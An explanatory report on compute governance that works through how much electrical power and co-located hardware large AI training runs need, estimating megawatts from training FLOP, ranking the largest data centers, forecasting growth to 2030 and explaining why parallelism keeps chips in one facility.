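# Computing power as a point of control for AI: the energy and co-located chips that large training runs need

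## Why regulators look at computing power

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or "compute", that developers need to build and run it. Compute comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers. The largest of these sites draw as much electricity as a city. Several governments have already written rules around compute. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Other rules set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute or a size of computing cluster above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required US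 companies to report models above 10²⁶ operations, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues published the first full case for such rules, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that compute is the input to AI that governments can most easily observe and control, and credited Tim Hwang, who wrote on the subject in 2018, as a forerunner. Understanding their argument requires some knowledge of how developers make AI models and the hardware they use.

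### Training, inference and the inputs to a model

Ben Buchanan's term "AI triad" (2020) covers the three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. The model learns from data, which for a language model includes a large share of the text on the internet. Algorithms are the methods and code that determine what happens to the data, and compute carries out the calculations. People supply the skill to combine the three, and sometimes skill alone advances the field. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with roughly the data and compute they already had.

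A model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them, and it lasts weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or take actions. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 consumed as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. A free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, by contrast, takes less energy than running a microwave oven for ten seconds. But there are a great many replies, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference.

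The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. Ostrovsky estimates that if every person on Earth did one such calculation each second, the training run would take about 400 million years. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s at the precision common in training. A 2024 iPad Pro manages about 38 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that the iPad would have needed about 400,000 years to train Grok 4.

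Developers have kept increasing training compute because it has improved their models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's error on its training task falls as compute, data and model size grow. The curves predict less reliably when a model will master a particular skill. Between about 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling roughly every six months, according to the figures in Sastry and colleagues. Over the same period, the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, a gain of less than a hundredfold. Developers made up the difference by spending more on chips and running far more of them together. This matters more to a regulator than the growth itself, because if better chips alone had supplied the growth, a frontier training run might still fit in a university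 basement.

### From the chip to the data center

An AI chip is a processor specialized for AI, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit) or a Google TPU (tensor processing unit). Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same capacity. A server holds several AI chips along with ordinary processors and storage. Nvidia's standard H100 server has eight AI chips and draws about 10 kilowatts. Servers are mounted in a rack, a steel cabinet a little over two meters tall. One current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. A rack in a data center that does no AI work commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold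 between 2020 and 2025, and projects a further fourfold rise by 2027.

A cluster consists of many racks linked so that their chips can work on one task. The links are called the interconnect, and engineers judge it by its bandwidth (the number of bits it carries per second) and its latency (the delay before they arrive). A data center is the building or campus that houses the racks with their power supply and cooling, and it may contain one or more clusters. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any set of chips that works as one system, even if the chips are in different places. Co-location means placing all the chips in one building or campus, which was the normal arrangement when they wrote.

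Electricity, like computation, is measured as a rate (power, in watts) and as a total (energy, in watt-hours). A 10-watt bulb draws 10 watts whenever it is on, but the energy it uses depends on how long it stays on. Analysts use power to work out how large a connection a site needs, and energy to measure how much electricity the site consumed over a training run.

A data center has two power figures, and confusing them can throw an estimate off by 40%. IT power is the most power the computing equipment will need, in megawatts, not what it is drawing at a given moment. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE, so a PUE of 1.4 adds 40% to what the computing equipment needs. Epoch AI has broken down the power needs of one recent Nvidia system at peak operation. Servers containing one megawatt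 of GPUs need 1.53 megawatts. Network switches and other equipment bring that to about 1.74 megawatts of IT power, and a PUE of 1.4 brings the whole facility to about 2.44. The GPUs, which do the training, therefore account for about 41% of the facility's power.

### The case that Sastry and colleagues made

Sastry and colleagues base their case on compute being detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and on its concentrated supply chain.

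Large AI systems are detectable because of their size. The paper's example is an Amazon system of 20,000 H100 chips. Each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers alone draw more than 25 megawatts, before networking, storage and cooling. The building can cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits and a power supply. Large sites were also rare in 2023, when only about 140 data centers worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts, by an estimate the paper cites. The Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle now has roughly 1,037 megawatts of IT power, far more than the "dozens of megawatts" the paper gave for a large AI system. That site ranks first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and its IT power exceeds the average draw of the city of San Diego.

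Compute is excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and a cloud company that rents out chips can close a customer's account. Compute is also rival in economic terms, because two users cannot have the same hour of the same chip.

A regulator can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but it is harder to establish what a developer has done with them. The 2024 paper's claim that compute "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" is therefore too strong. The paper itself noted that methods for measuring training compute were not yet fully standardized. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the rules and arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none of the three had an independent technical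 means of checking them.

A handful of firms dominate the chip supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometer generation and smaller, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-center GPU designs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. New suppliers face decades of development and very large costs, so a government with the cooperation of a few companies can influence most of the world's supply.

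Data and algorithms mostly lack these properties because they are information. Anyone who has downloaded a paper or a dataset can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not recall the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Talent is harder to copy, but regulators have no good measure of it, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control what researchers think about or whom they work with. Sastry and colleagues summed up the comparison in a set of ratings, which record their judgment and not a measurement:

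| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Most industries face rules on the finished product, but supporters of regulating computing power want governments to watch AI training because a trained model is hard to detect. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on perhaps a few dozen. If someone steals it or posts it online, no regulator can find every machine that runs it. During training, however, it depends on a large and expensive set of hardware. Supporters also expect rules on deployment, but think such rules could not by themselves prevent the most severe harms.

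Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government could use computing power to govern AI. Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI and on what scale. Governments could get it by requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers, or by keeping an international register of AI chips. Allocation means changing who has compute, as the United States does when it offers academics time on public machines through its National AI Research Resource. Enforcement means using compute to make people follow a rule. A cloud company could cut off a customer who breaks the rule, or manufacturers could build chips that connect at high speed to only a limited number of others, which would make them poorly suited to a large cluster. Such chips did not exist in 2024. An even more speculative idea is a cryptographic "start switch" that several parties would have to release together before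 a risky training run could begin.

The original paper presented these as options to study, and its nineteen authors disagreed about which were desirable. A month later, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) made the case to policymakers with the same reservation, that a government's ability to use compute in this way does not mean it always should. Several of the original paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, raised this point and called readers' suspicion healthy.

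### The premises behind the case

For a regulator who wants to act on the electricity and the buildings that AI training needs, the argument comes down to six claims:

1. The AI capabilities that governments worry about require large training runs.
2. A large training run needs a great deal of electrical power.
3. The chips for the run must sit together in one building or campus.
4. Outsiders can find a site of that size.
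5. Outsiders can learn whether the site is training a model, and on what scale.
6. Governments can attach rules to the site or its operator and make them hold.

Sastry and colleagues, who do not lay out the argument in this form, write that compute governance works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data center. They thought long-run trends were slowly weakening all three conditions. Any one of the six claims can also be false even if the other five are true.

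Dangerous capabilities might not need a large training run. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task after fewer than 10²³ operations of training, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Other researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single GPU. Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute each time it runs, and a fast shift in that direction could reduce the need for power-intensive data centers, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sastry and colleagues partly answer these concerns by arguing that although cheaper training brings any fixed level of capability within reach of more people, the most capable models will come from the few developers who can afford the largest runs, as long as extra compute keeps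 improving results. This helps a regulator who worries about the most capable models, but not one who worries about a fixed danger, such as a model good enough to help design a pathogen.

The size of a training run also does not fully determine how much power it needs. Power depends on how efficient the chips are and how long the developer is willing to wait. A developer who accepts a run twice as long can do the same work with half the chips and half the power. So far, competition has led developers to use more power rather than wait. Although chips have become more efficient, Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

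The 2024 paper claims that AI supercomputers are "highly detectable", but a footnote adds that decentralized training, spread over many data centers or using weaker hardware, might undermine this claim if it became more practical. The electricity demand would remain, but it would be divided among smaller sites that are harder to tell from ordinary data centers.

A large site might escape notice even with all its chips in one place. Its owner could put it underground or inside another industrial plant, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Heat makes such a site hard to hide, because racks as dense as those in AI data centers need large outdoor cooling units, which Epoch AI can identify in satellite images.

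Locating a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing. Outsiders often do not know which company is using a site, and one site can serve many users at once. Ansari points out that high power use alone does not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or other heavy computation. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the compute used for research and development at three developers, including OpenAI. The rest went largely to experiments and to models that were never released. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists classifying and verifying computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems.

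Lastly, a government may know what a site is doing and still have no rule that applies to it. Executive Order 14110 lasted about fifteen months. Chinese buyers have got around US export controls by smuggling chips and by renting them from cloud companies. Limits built into the chips would be harder to evade, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use.

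Some of the six claims matter more than others. If small training runs can produce the dangerous capabilities, finding large sites does not help. If developers no longer need to put their chips in one place, satellite images and power records become less useful, but the chips still come from a few manufacturers, and a government can still count them or restrict their sale.

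## Estimating the power a training run needs

The power a training run needs depends on the number of operations, the chips, how well the developer uses them and how long the run lasts. An analyst who knows or can guess these can calculate the power with simple arithmetic. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100 chips over 100 days needs 34 to 40 megawatts for the whole facility. The largest AI site has more than 30 times that capacity, so a regulator cannot assume that every run a law covers will need a giant data center.

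### From operations to megawatts

The estimate takes three steps:

Chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training)

IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Facility power = IT power × PUE

The first formula divides the total computation by the amount one chip completes during the run. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100%, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the US nonprofit energy research institute EPRI, puts typical utilization for large runs at 30 to 40%.

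The power formulas come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its database of AI data centers. The factor of 1.14 covers network switches and other computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 at sites run by the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere. These are peak values, for hot days when cooling uses the most power. Google's average PUE across its data centers in 2025 was 1.09.

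NVIDIA's data sheet for its eight-chip H100 server gives a peak speed of 32 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ per chip. That number assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic because some of the numbers are zero. As far as Epoch AI knows, frontier training runs do not use sparsity, so the correct peak is half as high, at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. Using the data sheet's figure without halving it would underestimate both the number of chips and the power by half.

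This peak also assumes that the chip stores each number in 8 bits. Using the more precise 16-bit format halves the figure again, to about 990 trillion FLOP/s for an H100. In August 2025 EPRI reported that developers had trained most recent models at 16 bits and would probably switch to 8 bits soon. Epoch AI now believes that most frontier runs use 8 bits.

The data sheet gives a maximum server power of about 10.2 kilowatts for eight chips, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest goes to the other parts of the server.

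One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. At 30% utilization, an H100 performs about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over the run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 19,500 chips. Multiplying by 1.275 kilowatts and by 1.14 gives 28 megawatts of IT power, and a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 raises that to between 34 and 40 megawatts. The same assumptions give these results for a smaller and a larger run:

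| Training compute | H100 chips | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,950 | 2.8 MW | 3.4–4.0 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 19,500 | 28 MW | 34–40 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 97,500 | 142 MW | 170–198 MW |

The bottom row is Epoch AI's estimate of the size of Grok 4, the largest training run for which it has a figure. The top row is the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A run at that threshold fits on about 240 servers and needs no more than 4 megawatts, too little to distinguish a site from thousands of ordinary data centers. Epoch AI's list of large sites starts at roughly 100 megawatts of IT power, so even the 10²⁶ run could take place at a site not on the list.

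### Comparing the estimates with real runs

xAI's Grok 3 makes a good test, because people outside the company know roughly how many chips it took and for how long. EPRI gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 100,000 H100s and perhaps 120 days. With the 8-bit speed and 30% utilization, the first formula gives 65,000 chips, a third too few. With the 16-bit speed and 40% utilization it gives 97,000, which is about right. Either xAI trained the model mostly at 16 bits or it got less than 20% of the chips' 8-bit peak. An outsider would usually not know which, and the uncertainty is worth a factor of two in the answer.

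The step from chips to power agrees better with published figures. It gives 145 megawatts of IT power for 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis at 139 megawatts in September 2024, when it had about that many chips. The two numbers may not be fully independent, since Epoch AI uses the same formula when it knows a site's chip count. EPRI gives the site's peak capacity as about 150 megawatts, including cooling. That looks a little low, because 139 megawatts of IT power would require 167 megawatts in total even at a PUE of 1.2.

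Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one chip working for one hour). This is close to the 234 million that the table's 97,500 chips would provide in 100 days. But Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 rest largely on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. They also fit poorly with the figures for Grok 3, since 100,000 chips running for 120 days would be 288 million H100-hours. Grok 4 would then have taken more operations than Grok 3 in less chip time. That is possible if xAI moved to 8-bit arithmetic in between, but one of the estimates may simply be wrong.

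Applying the H100 figures to an older model produces a larger error. OpenAI trained GPT-4 over a reported 90 to 100 days, using about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on EPRI's comparison with Grok 3. On H100s at 8-bit precision, that would take 7 or 8 megawatts. The actual cluster drew 22 megawatts because OpenAI used an earlier, less efficient generation of chips.

At the low end, training DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, needed only about 3 megawatts. The model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests with around a tenth of the training compute, so a run that needs little power can still produce a competitive model.

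### Chips, time and utilization

Each assumption in the 10²⁶ example is open to change. The table below alters one at a time:

| Assumption | Chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at 8 bits, 30% utilization, 100 days | 19,500 | 28 MW |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 39,000 | 57 MW |
| 50 days | 39,000 | 57 MW |
| 40% utilization | 14,600 | 21 MW |
| Nvidia B200 chips | 8,600 | 18 MW |
| 200 days | 9,700 | 14 MW |
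| Nine months | 7,100 | 10 MW |

EPRI reports that the B200, the successor to the H100, performs 127% more FLOP/s for 42% more power, so it delivers about 60% more FLOP/s per watt. The table assumes that the power drawn by the rest of the server grows in proportion to the chip's.

Higher utilization saves power because the run needs fewer chips, though each chip's peak power changes little. A badly organized run therefore needs a larger electrical connection than a well-organized one of the same size.

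The effects of these changes also multiply. A developer with B200s, 40% utilization and nine months could perform 10²⁶ FLOP with about 2,400 chips and 5 megawatts of IT power. Performing the same number of operations in 50 days with H100s at 16 bits would take 113 megawatts. Both runs would count the same under a rule based only on the number of operations.

Time is the easiest of these for a developer to change, since it takes no new hardware. Most recent frontier runs have lasted around 100 days. The longest that EPRI found among recent large models was 180 days, for Falcon-180B. Competition limits how long a run is worth continuing, because chips and training methods keep improving, and a rival who starts later can finish at the same time with a better model. An estimate from 2022 put this limit at 14 to 15 months, and Epoch AI has more recently put it at about nine months. The limit only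 applies to a developer who is racing others. A developer who mainly wanted to avoid detection could train for longer and use even less power.

### Where the electricity goes

The AI chips' 41% share of facility power comes from Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's GB200 system, a newer design than the H100 server. The same figures show where the rest goes at peak operation:

| Use | Share of facility power |
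|---|---|
| AI chips | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers, such as ordinary processors and internal links | 22% |
| Network switches and other computing equipment | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 29% |

The H100 example gives a similar result. Each chip uses 0.7 of the 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts that the facility must supply for it, or 34 to 40%. Cooling varies most from site to site, and Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

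These are all peak figures, which determine the size of the grid connection. Average draw during training is lower. Epoch AI assumes it is about three-quarters of the peak, and on that basis estimates that Grok 4 consumed 310 gigawatt-hours. By the same ratio, the 10²⁶ example would average 26 to 30 megawatts and consume 60 to 70 gigawatt-hours over its 100 days. An investigator who mistakes an average reading for the peak will therefore undercount the chips by about a quarter.

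### The largest sites

On Epoch AI's list of November 6, 2026, the New Carlisle site in Indiana is first, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI), is second with 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third with 824. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The top two differ by only 10%, so their order is far from certain.

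Ranking the sites by computing capacity changes the order. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts Colossus 2 first, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, or nearly 1,600 for each megawatt of IT power. In March 2026, New Carlisle had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and 910 megawatts of IT power. That is about 760 per megawatt, less than half as many as Colossus 2.

The difference comes from the chips, and it can be larger between countries. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, had about 150 megawatts of IT power in February 2026, or 16% of what Colossus 2 has now. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hub puts its computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2. A regulator who ranks sites by electricity alone will rank those with inefficient chips too high relative to those with the newest.

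A site's capacity also does not show the size of any training run. The site may not be running at full power, and several companies may share it. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding-tool company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as users of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them, so some of the buildings on a site may be unable to work together on one model.

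Companies also build more computing capacity than their largest run needs. EPRI expects them to do so for flexibility and gives the example of New Carlisle, where Amazon could use the finished campus for a single enormous run or for smaller models and inference. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest company-owned systems from 2019 to 2025 with the largest known training runs of the same years. The systems had about ten times the computing speed that the runs required. Part of that gap may come from the method, since the comparison uses each system's speed in its fastest number format and developers may have trained in a slower one. Grok 3 used a larger share of its system, at least half of Colossus 1's eventual capacity.

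Site capacity is more useful as an upper bound. If every chip at Colossus 2 worked on one model at 30% utilization, the site could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about 15 times the estimate for Grok 4. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 31 hours, and someone monitoring the site's power connection would see nothing unusual.

### How fast the numbers are growing

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with 237 megawatts. The New Carlisle site reached 398 megawatts in June 2025 and 910 megawatts in March 2026.

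Growth has slowed since then, with the record rising only from 910 to 1,037 megawatts in seven months. Construction plans also suggest slower growth. The largest site that Epoch AI expects is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in the spring of 2028, which would mean a doubling time of about 17 months from now on. However, the list of future sites is incomplete because Epoch AI adds a site only once construction has started, and it estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Some sites are also built quickly. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

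Pilz and colleagues collected public data on some 500 AI supercomputers and found that the power needs of the leading systems doubled about once a year. In January 2019, the system with the highest power needs was Summit, a US government machine that took 13 megawatts. By March 2025, it was Colossus 1, which took about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but the leading systems are the most likely to attract public reports.

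The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That figure is based on the leading AI chips, but a larger set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 improved by 26% a year. Because of these efficiency gains, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Those rates imply that each megawatt supports about 43% more computing each year.

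For a regulator, this means that a fixed number of megawatts supports more computation each year. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the 10²⁶ example would need about 5 megawatts of IT power in five years instead of 28, with the same duration and utilization.

### The forecast for 2030

In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training runs would draw 1 to 2 gigawatts each by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. They started from a simple relation:

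Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

If training compute grows fourfold each year while runs get 26% longer and hardware becomes 40% more efficient, the power a run needs grows about 2.3-fold a year (4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4)). That is close to the 2.2-fold annual growth observed since 2018.

For the years to 2030, they assumed that training compute would grow by a factor of 4.2 a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. They also assumed that efficiency would improve by 33 to 52% a year, where the higher figure allows for the switch to 8-bit arithmetic, and that training runs would lengthen by only 10 to 20% a year. They then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. In the median result, power grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, and 80% of the results lay between 2.2 and 2.9. Their trend line stood at about 80 megawatts at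 the start of 2025, so five years of growth at those rates would bring it to between 4 and 16 gigawatts.

The assumption about duration is the main reason the forecast is mostly above the past trend. If runs can no longer get much longer, developers must either use more chips at once to keep compute growing at the same rate or let that growth slow. If they let it slow, as EPRI acknowledges they might, the power figures would be too high. Epoch AI has since estimated that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that frontier runs will reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

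The forecast also leaves out most of the difficulty of supplying the electricity. Epoch AI said that growth on this scale might not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. Costs could also limit growth. Pilz and colleagues extended the trend in supercomputers and projected that the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and have two million chips, with hardware worth $200 billion. Their figure gives the forecast only limited support, because Epoch AI researchers worked on both and both extend recent growth.

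Later figures have not changed the range much. In July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote that frontier training could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the forecast assumed. With the middle values for efficiency and duration, power would then grow by a factor of about 3 a year instead of about 2.6. The slower growth in planned sites suggests a lower figure.

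The lower end of the forecast, 4 gigawatts, is close to what companies are already building. The Fairwater campus would need around 2.7 gigawatts in 2028, including cooling, so a 4-gigawatt run would need a site about 1.5 times as large. The upper end, 16 gigawatts, would be hard to supply in one place. The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts, so the run would need more than two plants of that size, and its developer would probably have to divide the chips among several sites.

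## Why training chips are placed in one facility

If a training run is divided among several sites, chips at different sites must exchange data because the parts of the calculation depend on each other. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) recorded one training step of a small Llama model from Meta on 16 GPUs, and each GPU took part in 202 data exchanges. Chips sit idle if these exchanges take too long, and the easiest way to keep the exchanges short is to put all the chips in one place. However, some kinds of exchange work over long distances much better than others.

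### One training step

In each training step, the chips process one batch of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million. Dividing the total by the maximum batch size gives about 235,000 steps, the figure in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

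Each step has four parts:

1. **Forward pass.** The tokens go through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of parameters and passes the results, known as activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces a prediction, and the software measures its error.
2. **Backward pass.** Working from the last layer to the first, the chips calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The result is the gradient, which has one number for every parameter. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.
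3. **Synchronization.** Groups of chips that worked on different tokens have different gradients, so they combine them into one.
4. **Update.** The chips adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Each training step uses the parameters updated in the previous step, so it normally has to wait for that update. Within a step, the layers also have to be computed in order. As the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data, the site's power draw can rise and fall, which may help an outsider recognize a training run.

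### Why one chip is not enough

Training a large model takes more memory than one chip has. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook How To Scale Your Model, gives a figure of ten bytes per parameter: two for the parameter itself and eight for two running averages that the usual update method needs. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, would need about 6.7 terabytes. Each GPU in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system has 288 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA, and Google's TPU 8t has 216, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Holding the model in memory would therefore take at least 24 of the GPUs or 32 of the TPUs.

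That count leaves out the activations, which the chips have to store during the forward pass for use in the backward pass. Activations can take far more space than the model. In one of the textbook's exercises, the parameters and averages of Llama 2 13B take about 130 gigabytes, while the activations for a batch of 16 million tokens take about 42 terabytes.

Memory requirements therefore set a minimum of dozens or hundreds of chips. Developers build much larger clusters because they want to finish training in about 100 days.

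### Four ways to divide the work

Developers can divide a training run among chips by tokens, within layers, between layers or between specialized parts of a layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) that these are the only ways to divide the multiplications that make up most of training. Large runs combine several of them.

**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and its own share of the batch. In the basic version, the groups exchange nothing during the forward pass and exchange gradients once per step. Each group receives about two numbers for every parameter, however many groups there are. This is a lot of data, but the calculation seldom has to wait for it. The gradient for the last layer is ready first, so the chips can send it while they compute the gradients for earlier layers.

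Chips in a group can split the work of sending data to other groups. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the example of Google's older TPU v5p, whose groups, called pods, contain up to 8,960 chips. Several pods can train one model together over the ordinary data center network without slowing down, as long as each pod processes at least 71,000 tokens per step. This is easy to achieve because large models use batches of millions of tokens.

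Developers cannot keep adding groups of chips indefinitely, because each group needs enough tokens to work on. They can enlarge the batch to supply more tokens, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve the gradient.

A common variant saves memory by dividing each copy of the model among a group of chips. The chips collect each layer's parameters just before they need them, so they have to exchange data at every layer.

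**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer across several chips, which each do part of the same multiplication. The chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Each layer needs two exchanges in the forward pass and at least two in the backward pass, and the chips mostly wait while the data moves. This method therefore needs very high bandwidth and very short delays. Even with the fast links inside a TPU v5p pod, most models can be split across only 8 to 16 chips this way before communication takes longer than calculation.

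**Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers, like stations on an assembly line. A group sends its activations only to the next station, so the method needs little bandwidth. The main problem is idle time. If the whole batch moved down the line together, only one station would be working at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another. In the simplest schedule, the idle share of the time is:

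Idle share = (stations − 1) ÷ (stations − 1 + microbatches)

With eight stations and eight microbatches, the chips are idle 47% of the time. With 56 microbatches, this falls to 11%. Newer schedules fill the gaps with parts of the backward pass and can remove nearly all the idle time. A longer delay between stations is tolerable if there are enough microbatches to keep every station busy.

**Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router selects one or a few of them for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so a token's activations may have to move to another chip at almost every layer. This takes less bandwidth than tensor parallelism, but the destinations change from token to token, and the next layer has to wait for the results.

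| Method | What the chips send | How often | Bandwidth needed | Delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | High in total, but many links can share it | Long |
| Pipeline | Activations | Once per microbatch at each station | Low | Moderate |
| Expert | Activations of individual tokens | Most layers | Medium | Short |
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | Several times per layer | Very high | Very short |

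*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes how Meta arranged these methods for Llama 4 on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Meta kept tensor parallelism on the fastest links. Pipeline traffic often passed between racks and sometimes between the large zones within a Meta data center. Data-parallel traffic traveled farthest, including between buildings.

### From the rack to the public internet

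Each step away from the chip brings less bandwidth per chip, longer delays or both. In this table, Gbps and Tbps are billions and trillions of bits per second:

| Level | Bandwidth | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack or pod | 19–29 Tbps per chip | A few hundred nanoseconds within a server |
| Data center network | 0.4–1.6 Tbps per chip | 1–50 microseconds |
| Fiber between sites | 51 Tbps per pair of fibers, shared by a whole site | 5 microseconds per kilometer |
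| Public internet | 60 Mbps for a home upload, 10 Gbps for a business | Up to several hundred milliseconds between countries |

The figures for racks come from Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs. Nvidia's specification page lists a bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second (24 Tbps) for each GPU, but an Nvidia data sheet lists 260 terabytes per second for the whole rack, or about 29 Tbps per GPU. Google extends its fastest links across many racks. A TPU 8t pod has up to 9,600 chips, each with 19.2 Tbps of bandwidth inside the pod and 400 Gbps outside it, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

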